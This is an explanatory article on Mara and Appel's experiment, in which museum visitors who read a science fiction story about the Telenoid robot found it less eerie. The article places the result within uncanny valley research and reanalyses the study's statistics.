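# Martina Mara and Markus Appel's experiment on science fiction and the eeriness of android robots

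## The uncanny valley and the idea that a story could ease it

In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), the psychologists Martina Mara and Markus Appel reported that museum visitors found a robot less eerie if they had read a short science fiction story about it before meeting it than if they had read a factual leaflet or nothing. The robot was Telenoid, a puppet-sized machine with a simplified human form. A remote operator controls its movements and speaks through it.

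Mara is a robot psychologist. She told an interviewer in the Volkswagen Foundation's *We Need Human-centered Robotics* that she studies how people experience robots rather than the robots themselves. Appel is a media psychologist who has long been interested in how stories change people's beliefs. When they first reported on the experiment, in *Tell Me Your Story, Robot* (2013), both worked at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria. Mara also worked at the Futurelab of Ars Electronica, the Linz arts and technology institution whose museum hosted the study. Appel moved to the University of Koblenz-Landau later that year and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), has held a chair at the University of Würzburg since 2017. Mara was still at the Linz university when she co-edited the collection *Contextualized Affective Interactions with Robots*.

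### Mori's curve

The idea that humanlike robots are eerie goes back to Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who in 1970 wrote a short essay for *Energy*, a magazine of Esso's Japanese subsidiary. In the authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), Mori plots affinity, roughly the warmth a person feels towards a thing, against how closely that thing resembles a human being. He compared the relation to a mountain hike, in which a walker heading for the summit sometimes has to go down. People tend to assume, he observed, that such relations only ever go up, the way a car goes faster as the driver presses the accelerator.

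An industrial robot sits near the origin of Mori's graph because it has no face or legs, and hardly anyone feels anything for it. A toy robot with a face, two arms, two legs and a torso sits halfway up the first hill, and children grow attached to it. As likeness increases further, affinity falls sharply. Mori's example is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins, fingernails and fingerprints. People take it for a real hand at a glance, but it becomes eerie when they shake it and feel a cold, boneless grip. Mori gave the hand a negative affinity value, which puts it near the bottom of the valley. The curve then climbs to a second peak, which represents healthy human beings.

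Mori guessed that movement exaggerates the whole curve, making the peaks higher and the valley deeper. People feel a little more affinity for an industrial robot when its gripper starts to move like a human hand, but the prosthetic hand becomes even creepier when it moves. He also described a robot face from that year's World Exposition in Osaka, which engineers had built with 29 pairs of artificial muscles. According to its designer, the face looked happy when it smiled at normal speed and creepy when the smile took twice as long. On this view, a machine can fall into the valley because of its timing alone, no matter how good it looks when still.

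Mori suggested that this reaction comes from an instinct for self-preservation that warns people off nearby dangers such as corpses, though he admitted that he had not thought deeply about the question. He more firmly advised designers to stop at the first peak and build things that are moderately humanlike and easy to like, because trying to reach the second peak risks falling into the valley. He gave the example of a wooden hand by a carver of Buddha statues, which has no fingerprints and keeps the colour of the wood, and which he did not find eerie at all.

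Mori did not base the uncanny valley on data. He told Norri Kageki, who interviewed him for *An Uncanny Mind* (2012), that it was an intuition, which came from a childhood dislike of wax figures and from the electronic prosthetic hands then in development. He agreed that no robots that looked like people existed in 1970, and he had meant the idea more as advice to designers than as a scientific statement. The essay drew no response when it appeared, and by Mori's account interest outside Japan began only after a robotics conference in 2005. For some years after that, English readers relied on a translation that Karl MacDorman had made in an hour for his own use. He later called it sloppy, according to Live Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation*. Despite this thin basis, the idea has acquired almost the status of a natural law, according to the critical study *No Place for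 Robots*. Researchers still disagree about whether people's reactions to actual robots follow the curve.

One of Mori's examples is close to what Mara and Appel would later try. A bunraku puppet, from the traditional Japanese puppet theatre, is less realistic on close inspection than the prosthetic hand. But the audience sits some way off, watches the whole figure move, and becomes absorbed in the performance, so Mori thought people might feel a high level of affinity for it. Even in the original essay, then, a thing's place on the curve depended partly on the circumstances in which people met it. Mori mainly advised designers to change the robot, but his puppet example suggests that one could also leave the robot as it is and change people's frame of mind when they meet it.

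### Androids, humanoids and Telenoid

The words for humanlike robots overlap in ordinary use. In *Meaning Through Fiction* (2016), Appel and Mara, with two co-authors, distinguished them by the designer's aim. An android is designed to copy human appearance as realistically as possible. A humanoid has the basic shape of a human body but is easy to recognise as a machine, for instance from its plainly artificial surface. In Mori's terms, humanoid builders aim for the first peak and android builders for the second, with the valley in between.

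Telenoid fits neither definition well. Its designer, Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, was already known for androids in the strict sense, including a remote-controlled double of himself that he showed at the Ars Electronica festival in 2009. Telenoid, which Osaka University and the Japanese research institute ATR developed that same year, is almost the opposite. In Osaka University's *Telenoid*, the lab describes a minimal human design meant to let the robot resemble any person. The body is covered in soft vinyl. The operator can be anywhere with an internet connection and needs only a laptop and a headset with sensors. The robot passes on the operator's voice and movements while the person at the other end hugs it. Tim Hornyak, in the National Geographic photo report *Pictures* (2010), described motors that turn the head and wiggle the arms of a "ghostly body", and wrote that Ishiguro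 intended it as a cheap stand-in for teachers and social workers who could not be in the room.

Ishiguro's group calls Telenoid an android, and so do Mara and Appel, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition because its designers weren't trying to make it as realistic as possible. This affects how far Mara and Appel's result generalizes. The 2015 title refers to "android robots", but the study used only Telenoid, which is humanlike in some respects and deliberately blank in others, unlike the nearly perfect replica that Mori imagined at the bottom of the valley.

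Telenoid's makers knew that it could put people off. According to Ars Electronica's *Telenoid* (2010), the festival's page for the robot's showing in Linz, it may look eerie at first, but people will adapt once they communicate through it. When a friend speaks through the robot, the page says, the listener can imagine the friend's face on it, and hugging it feels like hugging the friend. Kohei Ogawa, Shuichi Nishio and colleagues, members of the team behind the robot, found some support for this in *Exploring the Natural Reaction of Young and Aged Person with Telenoid* (2011). They interviewed visitors to a shopping mall, and almost half felt negative about Telenoid until they hugged it, then felt positive. In a second test, with people in their seventies to nineties, most had a good opinion of the robot, and everyone who interacted with it hugged it unprompted.

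The robot's own developers conducted these interviews, and people who warmed to it after a hug may have done so as much because they had a few minutes to get used to it as because of the hug. Still, the interviews suggest that the unease is real for many people and that it can fade quickly. Contact only helps if people are willing to pick up the robot while they still find it unpleasant, whereas a story can influence them before they have seen it.

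### Why a humanlike robot might threaten meaning

Mara and Appel expected a story to help because of the meaning maintenance model, a general theory in social psychology. Steven Heine, Travis Proulx and Kathleen Vohs proposed it in *The Meaning Maintenance Model* (2006). They define meaning as the relations that connect people, places, objects and ideas in ways a person expects. They hold that people need these connections, notice when they break, and try to restore them.

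Heine and colleagues open with a 1949 experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards in the wrong colours, such as black hearts. At first, most people took the black hearts for red ones. After repeated showings, they gradually caught on and adjusted their idea of what a card could look like. But about a tenth of them got stuck. They could tell that something was off but couldn't say what, and they often became acutely distressed. One exclaimed that they were no longer sure what a spade looked like. Heine and colleagues find this distress interesting because nothing was at stake except some playing cards.

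Heine and colleagues described three places where expected relations can fail. One is the outside world, where people expect snow to be cold and dogs not to speak. Another is the self, where people want to feel that they are somehow the same person they were ten years ago and that their actions agree with their beliefs. The last is the relation between the self and the world, which fails when people don't belong or find that their actions no longer have the consequences they expected. Heine and colleagues thought this last relation was generally the most important and that its breakdown motivated repair most strongly.

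People whose expectations break down can revise them, or reinterpret the anomaly until it fits, as Bruner and Postman's subjects did when they saw black hearts as red. The model adds a third response, which Heine and colleagues call fluid compensation. People may leave the anomaly unresolved and commit more strongly to other beliefs that are still intact, even unrelated ones. Reminders of death, for example, can lead people to value their own group more highly.

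A humanlike robot can be seen as similar to the black heart. Its face leads people to expect a living person, and its skin leads them to expect warmth. Mori's handshake becomes eerie when the hand turns out not to be warm. *The Five As of Meaning Maintenance*, a later paper on the model, also connects it to eeriness, including Sigmund Freud's account of the uncanny among the older ideas that the model is supposed to unify. In that account, the uncanny is a feeling that comes from unusual experiences in settings where people least expect them.

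Appel and colleagues wrote that a missing relation in any of the three domains is aversive, and they placed the difficulty with new technology in two of them. In the outside world, people often have no working mental picture of the technology, just as they had none of the aeroplane in the early twentieth century. In the relation between self and world, people may accept that society is filling up with such machines but see no link between the machines and their own lives, which is likely to alienate them.

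The model explains why anomalies are uncomfortable, but many anomalies are not creepy. An aeroplane was new and strange in 1905, but it did not make people feel what Mori felt in front of a wax figure. To explain why a robot is eerie, one must also assume that the general discomfort takes the form of eeriness when the anomaly looks human, which is plausible. The theory therefore does little to explain the shape of Mori's curve, but it does give a reason to think that the discomfort might shrink if someone supplied the missing framework.

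### What a story adds to the facts

Appel and colleagues gave several reasons why a story should be good at supplying one. A story by definition consists of related events. It usually has a setting, an event, an attempt to deal with it and a consequence, all of which depend on what the characters want, and the plot lines connect towards the end. Scriptwriting guides even recommend that events follow from the protagonist's character, so that they look inevitable in hindsight, which real events seldom do. A reader who finishes a story about an unfamiliar machine therefore has some idea of what it is for, who would want it and how it behaves. A reader who was caught up in the story may also feel some personal connection to the machine, which addresses the worry about alienation.

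The Mary Sue's *Giving a Robot an Origin Story Makes You More Likely to Trust It* reprinted a passage from the Telenoid story. Two people on Earth live far apart and want to talk to or sense each other, so "a robot of the Telenoid species is called from Telvikos" and travels to them through time and space. The passage is fanciful, but in a couple of sentences it gives the robot a home, a job and somebody who needs it. Appel and colleagues, however, expected the most from stories set in the near future and based on present-day technology, which they thought would be especially relevant for giving meaning to machines that people might actually encounter.

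The leaflet is a hard comparison for the story because it can also state that the robot carries a person's voice and helps old people keep in touch with their families. These facts relate the robot to human life, so if meaning is relation, a decent leaflet should provide some. But the leaflet lacks a character with a goal and a sequence of events that leads somewhere. The theory therefore seems to predict that the story will help more than the leaflet, and the leaflet more than nothing. Mara and colleagues predicted this order in their 2013 report, for how useful visitors would find Telenoid and how willing they would be to have one at home.

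The story hypothesis also does not draw on fluid compensation, the most distinctive part of the meaning maintenance model, in which people respond to a threat to meaning by holding more firmly to unrelated beliefs. Readers get the story before they encounter the robot, and it concerns the robot itself, so it would work more by preventing the threat than by repairing its effects.

Research on narrative persuasion, the influence of stories on attitudes and intentions, gave a second reason for the same prediction. Psychologists in this field attribute much of a story's influence to transportation, which means being so absorbed in a story that attention, imagery and feeling are all focused on its world. Transported readers argue back less, and Mara and colleagues cite evidence that a story's effect on beliefs can grow over time. A story might therefore help readers warm to Telenoid by lowering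 their resistance, whether or not it made the robot easier to understand. But there was some reason to doubt that science fiction would work as well as other fiction. Appel and colleagues describe a study by David Rapp and co-workers in which people used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world. They used it less than when the same information came from a more everyday story, perhaps because readers keep what they learn from fantastic stories separate from what they know about the real world.

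## The museum experiment with the Telenoid robot

Mara and Appel tested their idea on 75 visitors to the Ars Electronica Center, a museum in Linz. The participants, 42 of them women, were between 17 and 68 years old, with an average age of 31. None had encountered Telenoid before. Mara and colleagues described the procedure and reported some of the results in their 2013 conference paper. An unpublished manuscript by Mara and Appel on the eeriness ratings, dated 2012, became the 2015 article.

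In the entrance hall, the researchers assigned each visitor at random to one of three groups. One group read a short story about the robot, another read an information leaflet about it, and the third read nothing. The visitors then went to an exhibition hall, sat on a sofa and held the robot on their laps while it talked to them. After five minutes they filled in a questionnaire about the encounter.

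A museum employee spoke through the robot and asked every visitor the same prepared questions, such as how they had travelled there. The employee did not know what each visitor had read. According to *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots*, another study that used Telenoid, the operator gets live sound and video of the person with the robot, and the robot's lips follow the operator's speech. The operator can therefore see the visitor, who sees only the robot.

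The operator did not know which visitors had read the story, which reduced the risk of bias. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, an experiment with two other robots, people gave an average eeriness rating of 3.30 when the robot behaved negatively towards them and 3.03 when it behaved positively. An operator who knew who had read the story and spoke a little more warmly to them could therefore have produced a difference in eeriness even if the story had no effect. The safeguard was probably not perfect, since a visitor could have mentioned the story during the conversation, but the prepared questions left little room for that.

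### The story and the leaflet

Mara and colleagues wanted the two texts to differ only in their narrative form. Each was one page long and covered the same points about how Telenoid looks, how it works and what it is for. The researchers adapted the leaflet from one the museum already gave to visitors, so they compared the story with a realistic alternative.

The story used this material to tell of a robot summoned from Telvikos to connect two people on Earth. The passage that The Mary Sue reprinted calls Telenoid a "communication robot of the new interstellar time" and its means of travel "Chronoportation".

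The story and the leaflet gave the same facts about the robot, but the story added a distant planet and time travel, and it was probably more fun to read. It also called the robot a member of a species, which makes it sound more like a living creature than a piece of equipment. Any of these differences might have changed how visitors saw the robot, whether or not the text had a plot.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of science fiction from the effect of stories in general. The title of the 2015 article attributes the effect to science fiction, but no group read a realistic story, for example one about a grandmother who uses Telenoid to talk to her grandson. A realistic story might have worked just as well or better.

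### What the visitors reported

Mara and Appel reported in 2015 that visitors who had read the story rated the robot as significantly less eerie than visitors in either of the other groups did. Story readers also saw the robot as more humanlike, which statistically accounted for their lower eeriness ratings. According to *Research Bulletin*, a 2015 summary on the psychology-of-fiction blog OnFiction, they also found Telenoid more appealing and felt more comfortable with it.

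The article's abstract gives these findings without group means, test statistics or the size of the indirect effect. The 2013 paper has figures for two other outcomes from the same questionnaire, and Mara and colleagues noted there that eeriness and human-likeness showed a similar pattern. Those figures give only a rough idea of how large the eeriness effect might have been.

The first of these outcomes was usefulness. Visitors rated six statements on a seven-point scale, such as that Telenoid "makes everyday life easier" or "is practical". The second was adoption intention, measured with five statements about buying the robot and using it at home. Both sets of statements were internally consistent, with reliability coefficients of .86 and .90 out of a possible 1. The table shows the average ratings that Mara and colleagues reported, with standard deviations in brackets.

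| Outcome | Story | Leaflet | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 5.24 (0.98) | 4.50 (1.23) | 3.92 (1.18) |
| Adoption intention | 3.95 (1.55) | 2.74 (1.53) | 2.94 (1.37) |

Mara and colleagues tested each outcome with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread of ratings within each group. What people had read accounted for about 19% of the variation in usefulness ratings (F(2, 69) = 8.03, p = .001) and about 11% of the variation in adoption ratings (F(2, 69) = 4.44, p = .015).

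The second number in the brackets after F is the number of people minus the number of groups, so these tests covered 72 people rather than 75. OnFiction also gives the number of participants as 72. Mara and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other three, who may have left some answers blank.

The average usefulness ratings followed the order the researchers had predicted, but leaflet readers gave slightly lower adoption ratings than people who had read nothing. Mara and colleagues concluded that the leaflet had no effect of the kind the story had. That is a fair reading of the adoption ratings, but leaflet readers rated usefulness 0.58 points higher than the no-text group did. An experiment of this size would detect a true difference that large only about a third of the time, so the leaflet may well have raised the usefulness ratings a little.

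Mara and colleagues also asked why story readers were more willing to adopt the robot than leaflet readers. They used the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. In this model, people intend to use a technology when they think it will be useful to them. The data fitted the model. Once the analysis accounted for usefulness ratings, the story had no reliable further effect on willingness to adopt the robot, which the researchers called full mediation.

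Mara and Appel estimated the indirect effect by bootstrapping: they drew 5,000 new samples at random from the original participants and repeated the calculation for each. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.48. It excludes zero, so the result counts as significant, but it is too wide to show much about how much usefulness mattered. If these are points on the adoption scale, as is usual with this method, the part of the effect that ran through usefulness could be almost nothing or more than the whole 1.21-point gap between story and leaflet readers.

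The Mary Sue reported that story readers were "a third more likely" to want to adopt the robot, and the electronics site EEJournal reposted the passage. The figure seems to come from dividing the story group's average adoption rating by the no-text group's, since 3.95 is 34% higher than 2.94. But a rating is not a probability, and the ratio depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would average 2.95 and 1.94, and story readers would seem 52% more likely to want to adopt the robot.

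The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average story reader was roughly neutral about having a Telenoid at home, while the other groups leaned against it. The press figure may not exaggerate the effect, because if the ratings followed a bell curve, about half of the story readers would have been above the midpoint, more than twice the share in the no-text group (a little over a fifth). The Mary Sue also claimed in its headline that an origin story makes people more likely to trust a robot, but trust is not among the outcomes in the 2013 paper.

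### How strong the statistical evidence is

The comparison between the story and the leaflet is the most important for the theory, because both groups read something and learned similar facts. The 2013 paper does not give the group sizes, but if the 72 people were divided evenly into groups of 24, the published means and standard deviations give F values of about 8.2 and 4.6 for this comparison. These are close to the reported 8.03 and 4.44, so the real groups were probably of similar size.

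Story readers rated usefulness 0.74 points higher than leaflet readers did. Dividing this difference by the typical spread of ratings within the two groups, about 1.11 points, gives a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of about 0.67. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about .03, so a gap at least this large would occur around 3% of the time if the two texts had the same effect.

However, comparing three groups in pairs takes three tests, which makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. That raises .03 to about .08, above the usual threshold of .05. The corrected value for the difference in adoption between story readers and people who had read nothing is about .06. The other two story comparisons remain significant, with corrected values of about .02 for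 adoption compared with the leaflet group and below .001 for usefulness compared with the group that read nothing.

Mara and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction and reported that the story group scored significantly higher than both other groups on both outcomes. Their group sizes or tests may have differed from the ones assumed here. For example, one-sided tests would bring all four comparisons below .05, and the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect. The recalculation therefore shows that the story's advantage over the leaflet in usefulness is close enough to the threshold for an ordinary choice of test to decide whether it is significant, but not that the researchers made a mistake.

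Small groups also make effects harder to detect. With 24 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.83, or 0.96 after the correction, both large effects for psychology. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, cite an average correlation of .21 for effects in social psychology, which corresponds to a d of about 0.43. An experiment with groups of 24 would detect an effect of that size about 30% of the time, and would need about 85 people per group to detect it 80% of the time.

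When a small study finds a significant effect, it tends to overestimate its size. With 24 people per group, a difference must reach about d = 0.58 to be significant, even without a correction. If the true effect were 0.43, every significant result in favour of the story would therefore be too large. Leichtmann and colleagues believe this problem is common in research on how people respond to robots. They describe a team that doubted its own experiment with 42 participants and ran three larger versions, with 140, 200 and 396 people. Most of the original results did not replicate.

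Mara and Appel later became stricter about sample size. In a 2016 study of a science fiction film, Appel and colleagues cited 20 people per group as the recommended minimum and planned for at least 25. In *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 49 studies, Mara, Appel and Gnambs warned that 20 per group is not enough. They cited the methodologist Joseph Simmons and his co-workers, who had pointed out that samples of that size are too small even to show that men weigh more than women. They also asked researchers to report the size of each subgroup, which the 2013 paper had not done.

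The museum experiment was fairly large for the field. The median sample in the meta-analysis had 21 people, fewer than each group in Linz if the groups were equal in size. But the 2013 and 2015 papers are not independent evidence, because both use ratings from the same visitors. If chance had put a few more robot enthusiasts in the story group, they would probably have rated Telenoid as more useful, desirable and humanlike and less eerie all at once.

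### What the design can and cannot show

The main reason to take the result seriously is that the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so age, interest in technology and liking for science fiction could differ between the groups only by chance. They also assigned people before they met the robot, which matters because people who find a robot creepy may avoid it. Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025), in *Conversations with Andrea*, interviewed visitors to a car museum in Germany where people could talk to a realistic android. Of the fourteen interviewees who had not interacted with it, five gave an uncanny feeling as a reason. A study that surveyed only people who had chosen to talk to the android would have missed these five.

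The Linz participants were also more varied than those in most robot research. In the meta-analysis by Mara and colleagues, 79% of the samples consisted mainly of students or university staff, and the median age was 25. But people who visit a technology museum and agree to join a study are probably more curious about robots than average, so the result may not apply to people who want nothing to do with robots.

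The visitors also met an actual robot. Such meetings are expensive to arrange, which helps explain why these studies are small. Leichtmann and colleagues want larger samples, but they warn that demanding them could push researchers towards cheap online studies in which nobody interacts with a robot. Mara and Appel would have had more participants if they had used a questionnaire about a photograph, but they could not have learned how people feel with a talking Telenoid on their lap.

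The experiment used only one story, one leaflet and one robot, however, so it is hard to know how far the result generalizes. The story may have been unusually charming, or the leaflet unusually dull. More visitors would not have solved this problem, because they would have read the same two texts. Mara and colleagues acknowledged that the test should be repeated with other robots, and Heisler and Becker-Asano point out that most androids look much more human than Telenoid.

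The visitors rated the robot straight after a single five-minute meeting, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts. A story might give people a lasting way to think about the robot, or it might only help for the first few minutes, until people who hadn't read it get used to the robot too. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, the average eeriness rating was 3.25 after the first meeting with a robot and 3.11 after the third, a small drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. If Telenoid's eeriness fades that slowly, people who hadn't read the story would go on finding the robot eerier than readers did for a long time. Leichtmann and colleagues caution that results from people who know robots only from science fiction films may not hold once robots are common at work and at home.

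The mediation result is weaker evidence than the main effect. The researchers chose at random which visitors read the story, but they only measured how humanlike each visitor found the robot, and they did so after the conversation, in the same questionnaire as eeriness. Visitors may have called Telenoid more humanlike because they felt at ease with it, which would reverse the proposed order of cause and effect. Or the story may have put people in a good mood that improved all their ratings. The mediation by usefulness in the 2013 paper has the same weakness, since people who like a robot may also rate it as more useful.

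To test whether human-likeness explains the story's effect, researchers would have to change the robot's human-likeness independently of the story, for instance by giving it a more or less human voice. Mara and Appel expected the story to help by giving meaning to an unfamiliar machine. Even a positive result would not fully support that theory, because seeing a robot as more humanlike is not the same as finding that it makes sense.

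## How the result fits with research on humanlike robots and eeriness

Mara and Appel's story made Telenoid seem more human and less eerie, and the ratings suggested that it was less eerie because it seemed more human. On Mori's uncanny valley curve, people like a robot more as it becomes more human, except in one range close to human likeness, where they find it creepier. The result contradicts the curve only if Telenoid falls in that range.

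The museum experiment used a single robot, so it can't show where Telenoid sits on the uncanny valley curve. According to Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, a test of the curve requires figures at several levels of human-likeness (at least three by one standard and five by a stricter one) and separate ratings of how human each figure is. The results must also show a dip in people's reactions to the nearly human figures. Evidence of Telenoid's position therefore has to come from other research.

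### Where Telenoid sits on the curve

The simplest reading is that Telenoid is still on the first slope of Mori's curve, where a little more human-likeness makes a robot more appealing. The 2022 meta-analysis by Mara and colleagues supports this, since it found that people liked robots more as human-likeness rose from low to medium levels. This reading fits the direction of the effect, but it doesn't explain why there was eeriness for the story to reduce, because Telenoid unsettles many people and nothing on Mori's first slope is creepy.

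There is also some evidence that Telenoid is past the first peak. For *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley and Individuals’ Need for Structure* (2017), Lischetzke, Izydorczyk and colleagues blended the faces of eight robots, including Telenoid, with human faces in seven steps. Each of 316 people rated 28 of the resulting images. On average, the faces became eerier as the first human features were blended in, and the eeriest blends were closer to the robot end than to the human end. The researchers attributed this to their robots already being moderately humanlike. If that is true of Telenoid, making it look more human should make it eerier. However, this result is an average over eight robots, and blended faces can look wrong for reasons unrelated to human-likeness.

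Lischetzke and colleagues say they took their questions about human-likeness from the scale that Mara and Appel had used. In their study, higher scores on these similar questions went with more eeriness over part of the range, whereas in Mara and Appel's they went with less. This may be because the blending changed the faces, whereas the story changed nothing about the robot. The scale includes pairs such as "inanimate" and "living", so a visitor who had just read about a member of the Telenoid species could rate the robot closer to "living" without thinking that its face looked any more like a person's.

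The story is much less likely to have moved Telenoid up the far side of the valley, towards the second peak. Visitors would have had to take a puppet-sized vinyl figure for something close to a real person, and far more realistic robots still unsettle people. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots and asked for three words to describe it. One of them, Nadine, had the highest human-likeness score in a database of 251 robots, 96.95 out of 100. The 60 people who saw Nadine used words like "eerie" or "unsettling" 14 times, compared with three times for a small humanoid and three times for a plain machine with a gripper.

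Karl MacDorman, who translated Mori's essay, doubts that eeriness depends so neatly on a robot's place on the graph. "You can get into the uncanny at all levels of humanness," he told Hurt, in *The Creepy Feeling in the Uncanny Valley*. He said Telenoid is "kind of uncanny" even though its designer meant it not to be. Another robot he showed Hurt was less human than R2-D2 but still unsettled many people, perhaps because it seemed to have four eyes. MacDorman treats the graph as a rule of thumb and suspects that the feeling comes from a mismatch between features that look human and features that don't.

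*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) fits this view. It compared three robots, Spider, Two-Foot and Unitree. People found Two-Foot the eeriest, and it ranked between the other two in human-likeness. The paper presents this as a clear uncanny valley, but it tested only three robots, so people may have been reacting to some other feature of Two-Foot that they disliked.

If MacDorman is right, calling Telenoid an android makes little difference to how eerie it seems. But it is unclear whether a story that helps people make sense of Telenoid's blankness would also help with Nadine, which looks like a woman and turns out to be a machine.

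### Whether liking explains both ratings

The other explanations for the mediation are that a good mood raised every rating or that feeling at ease made the robot seem more human. Either would work only if good feelings raised ratings of human-likeness.

The meta-analysis by Mara and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that liking a robot strongly affects how human people rate it. People liked robots that talked or made sounds more than mute ones, by about 0.27 points, but did not rate them as more human. They rated moving robots as more human than still ones, by about 0.35 points, but did not like them more. If liking had a strong effect, the two ratings should have risen together. The comparison is rough because it involves different robots in different studies, and the studies' coders often disagreed about whether a robot had moved.

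The face-blending experiment also leaves little room for a general attitude to influence both ratings. Differences between raters accounted for 19% of the variation in eeriness ratings but only 3% of the variation in human-likeness ratings, so people largely agreed on how human the faces looked even though some found them much creepier than others did. However, these raters had seen examples from both ends of the range before they started. The museum visitors had one robot and nothing to compare it with, so their mood could have affected their ratings more. Spillover may explain part of the museum result, but these studies give no sign that it is usually strong.

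### Why two meta-analyses seem to disagree

Two meta-analyses of the uncanny valley from 2022 give very different impressions. One, by Mara and colleagues, combined 131 evaluations of robots by 3,556 people. Liking rose with human-likeness and then levelled off about three-quarters of the way along the scale, with no drop. But the data could hardly have shown a drop, because most robots scored below the midpoint for human-likeness, almost none averaged more than 3.5 out of 5, and a third of the evaluations concerned a single small humanoid called NAO. The researchers concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject Mori's main claim.

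*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) found a large uncanny valley effect, a difference of about one standard deviation (Hedges' g = 1.01). Hedges' g is a measure much like Cohen's d.

The two teams selected different studies. Diel and co-workers included blended and distorted faces, which researchers can make as nearly human as they like. Mara and colleagues accepted only robots, or pictures and videos of them, and excluded blends, drawings and verbal descriptions. They also required studies to use the Godspeed questionnaire, and analysed its likability ratings. Diel and co-workers accepted many measures, including eeriness, and a person can like a robot while finding it a little eerie. So it may well be that people recoil from some nearly human faces and that the robots in most laboratories are not human enough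 to provoke this.

Studies also differ in how people encounter the robot. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust, most of which used still pictures or imagined situations. Many found that the effect lowered trust, while others found no influence. Very few participants in this literature have held a robot and talked to it for five minutes, as the museum visitors did.

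### Looking human and seeming to feel

The mediation result is harder to reconcile with research on the minds that people see in robots, some of it by Appel and Mara. Psychologists distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as pain. In four online experiments, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020, *The uncanny of mind in a machine*) gave people short descriptions of a new generation of robots. People found the robots eerier when they were described as more human. Robots that could feel seemed eeriest, followed by robots that could plan ahead and control themselves, and then by robots that were mere tools.

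In *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021) tried the reverse, describing robots as unable to feel. They showed 782 Americans a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, in either a humanlike or a mechanical version. Half of the participants first read that robots cannot feel love, pain or anything else and are "merely a collection of cold silicon circuits". The message lowered the humanlike Kaspar's average uncanniness rating from 2.90 to 2.27 on a seven-point scale, but made no reliable difference for the mechanical version.

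Yam and colleagues then repeated the test with 349 guests at a Japanese hotel where robots handle the check-in. A research assistant welcomed the guests and told half of them that the robots had no feelings. Among guests who then dealt with a humanoid receptionist, those who had heard this rated its uncanniness 3.14 on average, compared with 3.93 for those who got only the welcome. Both drops come to about half a standard deviation. The message did not make guests less satisfied with the robot. Yam and colleagues admit that the message was heavy-handed, and some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

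One text therefore made a robot less eerie by making it seem more human, and another by making it seem less human. "Human" probably means something different in each case, so the results need not conflict. In the hotel, guests who thought the robot could feel tended to find it more uncanny (a correlation of .35). Guests who thought it could think and plan tended to find it slightly less uncanny (−.14) and to be more satisfied with it (.38). A story that made Telenoid seem purposeful, without giving it an inner life, could have made it more human in a way that people don't mind. In the passage that The Mary Sue reprinted, the two people on Earth feel longing, while the robot has a job to do.

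A robot's looks also affect how eerie it seems, apart from the feelings people perceive in it. Among Americans who had not read the message, the humanlike Kaspar scored about one point higher for uncanniness than the mechanical version, and perceived feelings accounted for only about 0.14 points of that difference. In the hotel they accounted for more, about 0.40 points of a 0.9-point gap. Kopecka and Such also asked their participants how they would expect the robot to explain its actions, such as making coffee. The share of explanations that implied some kind of mind rose from 64% for the machine with the gripper to 74% for Nadine. These explanations mostly concerned what the robot knew, wanted or noticed. Only four of the 1,800 answers mentioned a feeling, even though Nadine struck some people as eerie. But household chores give a robot little reason to mention feelings, so people may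 have perceived more feeling in Nadine than their answers showed.

Another possibility is that both texts worked by making clear what kind of thing the robot was. Yam and colleagues concede that their message may have made the robot less ambiguous, and "a collection of circuits" is a clear category. The story offered a different one, a visitor whose job is to connect people. One of the online experiments by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues gives this idea some support, because robots with minds were less eerie when the researchers introduced them as working in nursing. People may see a reason for a robot to have feelings when those feelings would be useful in its work. The museum leaflet is a problem for this explanation, since it also told visitors what Telenoid was for but did not reduce eeriness as the story did.

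### People who dislike ambiguity

If eeriness comes from a failure of meaning, people who are especially bothered by such failures should feel it more. Lischetzke and colleagues tested this with a questionnaire on the need for structure. One part measures how much people enjoy an orderly life, and the other measures how badly they react when order is missing, with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". The researchers expected people who scored high on the second part to have a deeper uncanny valley.

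In their first experiment, 226 people each rated a robot face, a human face and a half-and-half blend. The blends were the eeriest, at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 4.00 for the robots and 2.83 for the humans. The need for structure made no difference in this experiment, but it did in the second, which used seven steps from robot to human. There, people who reacted badly to missing order had a deeper uncanny valley, as predicted.

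The researchers call this evidence tentative, and there are two further reasons for caution. First, people who liked an orderly life unexpectedly had a shallower valley once the analysis accounted for the other part of the questionnaire. Second, people who react badly to disorder also tend to be more anxious in general. The first experiment measured neuroticism but the second did not, so the deeper valley may partly reflect a general tendency to react badly to things. A more direct test would be to give the Telenoid story to people with high and low scores and see whether it helps the high scorers more.

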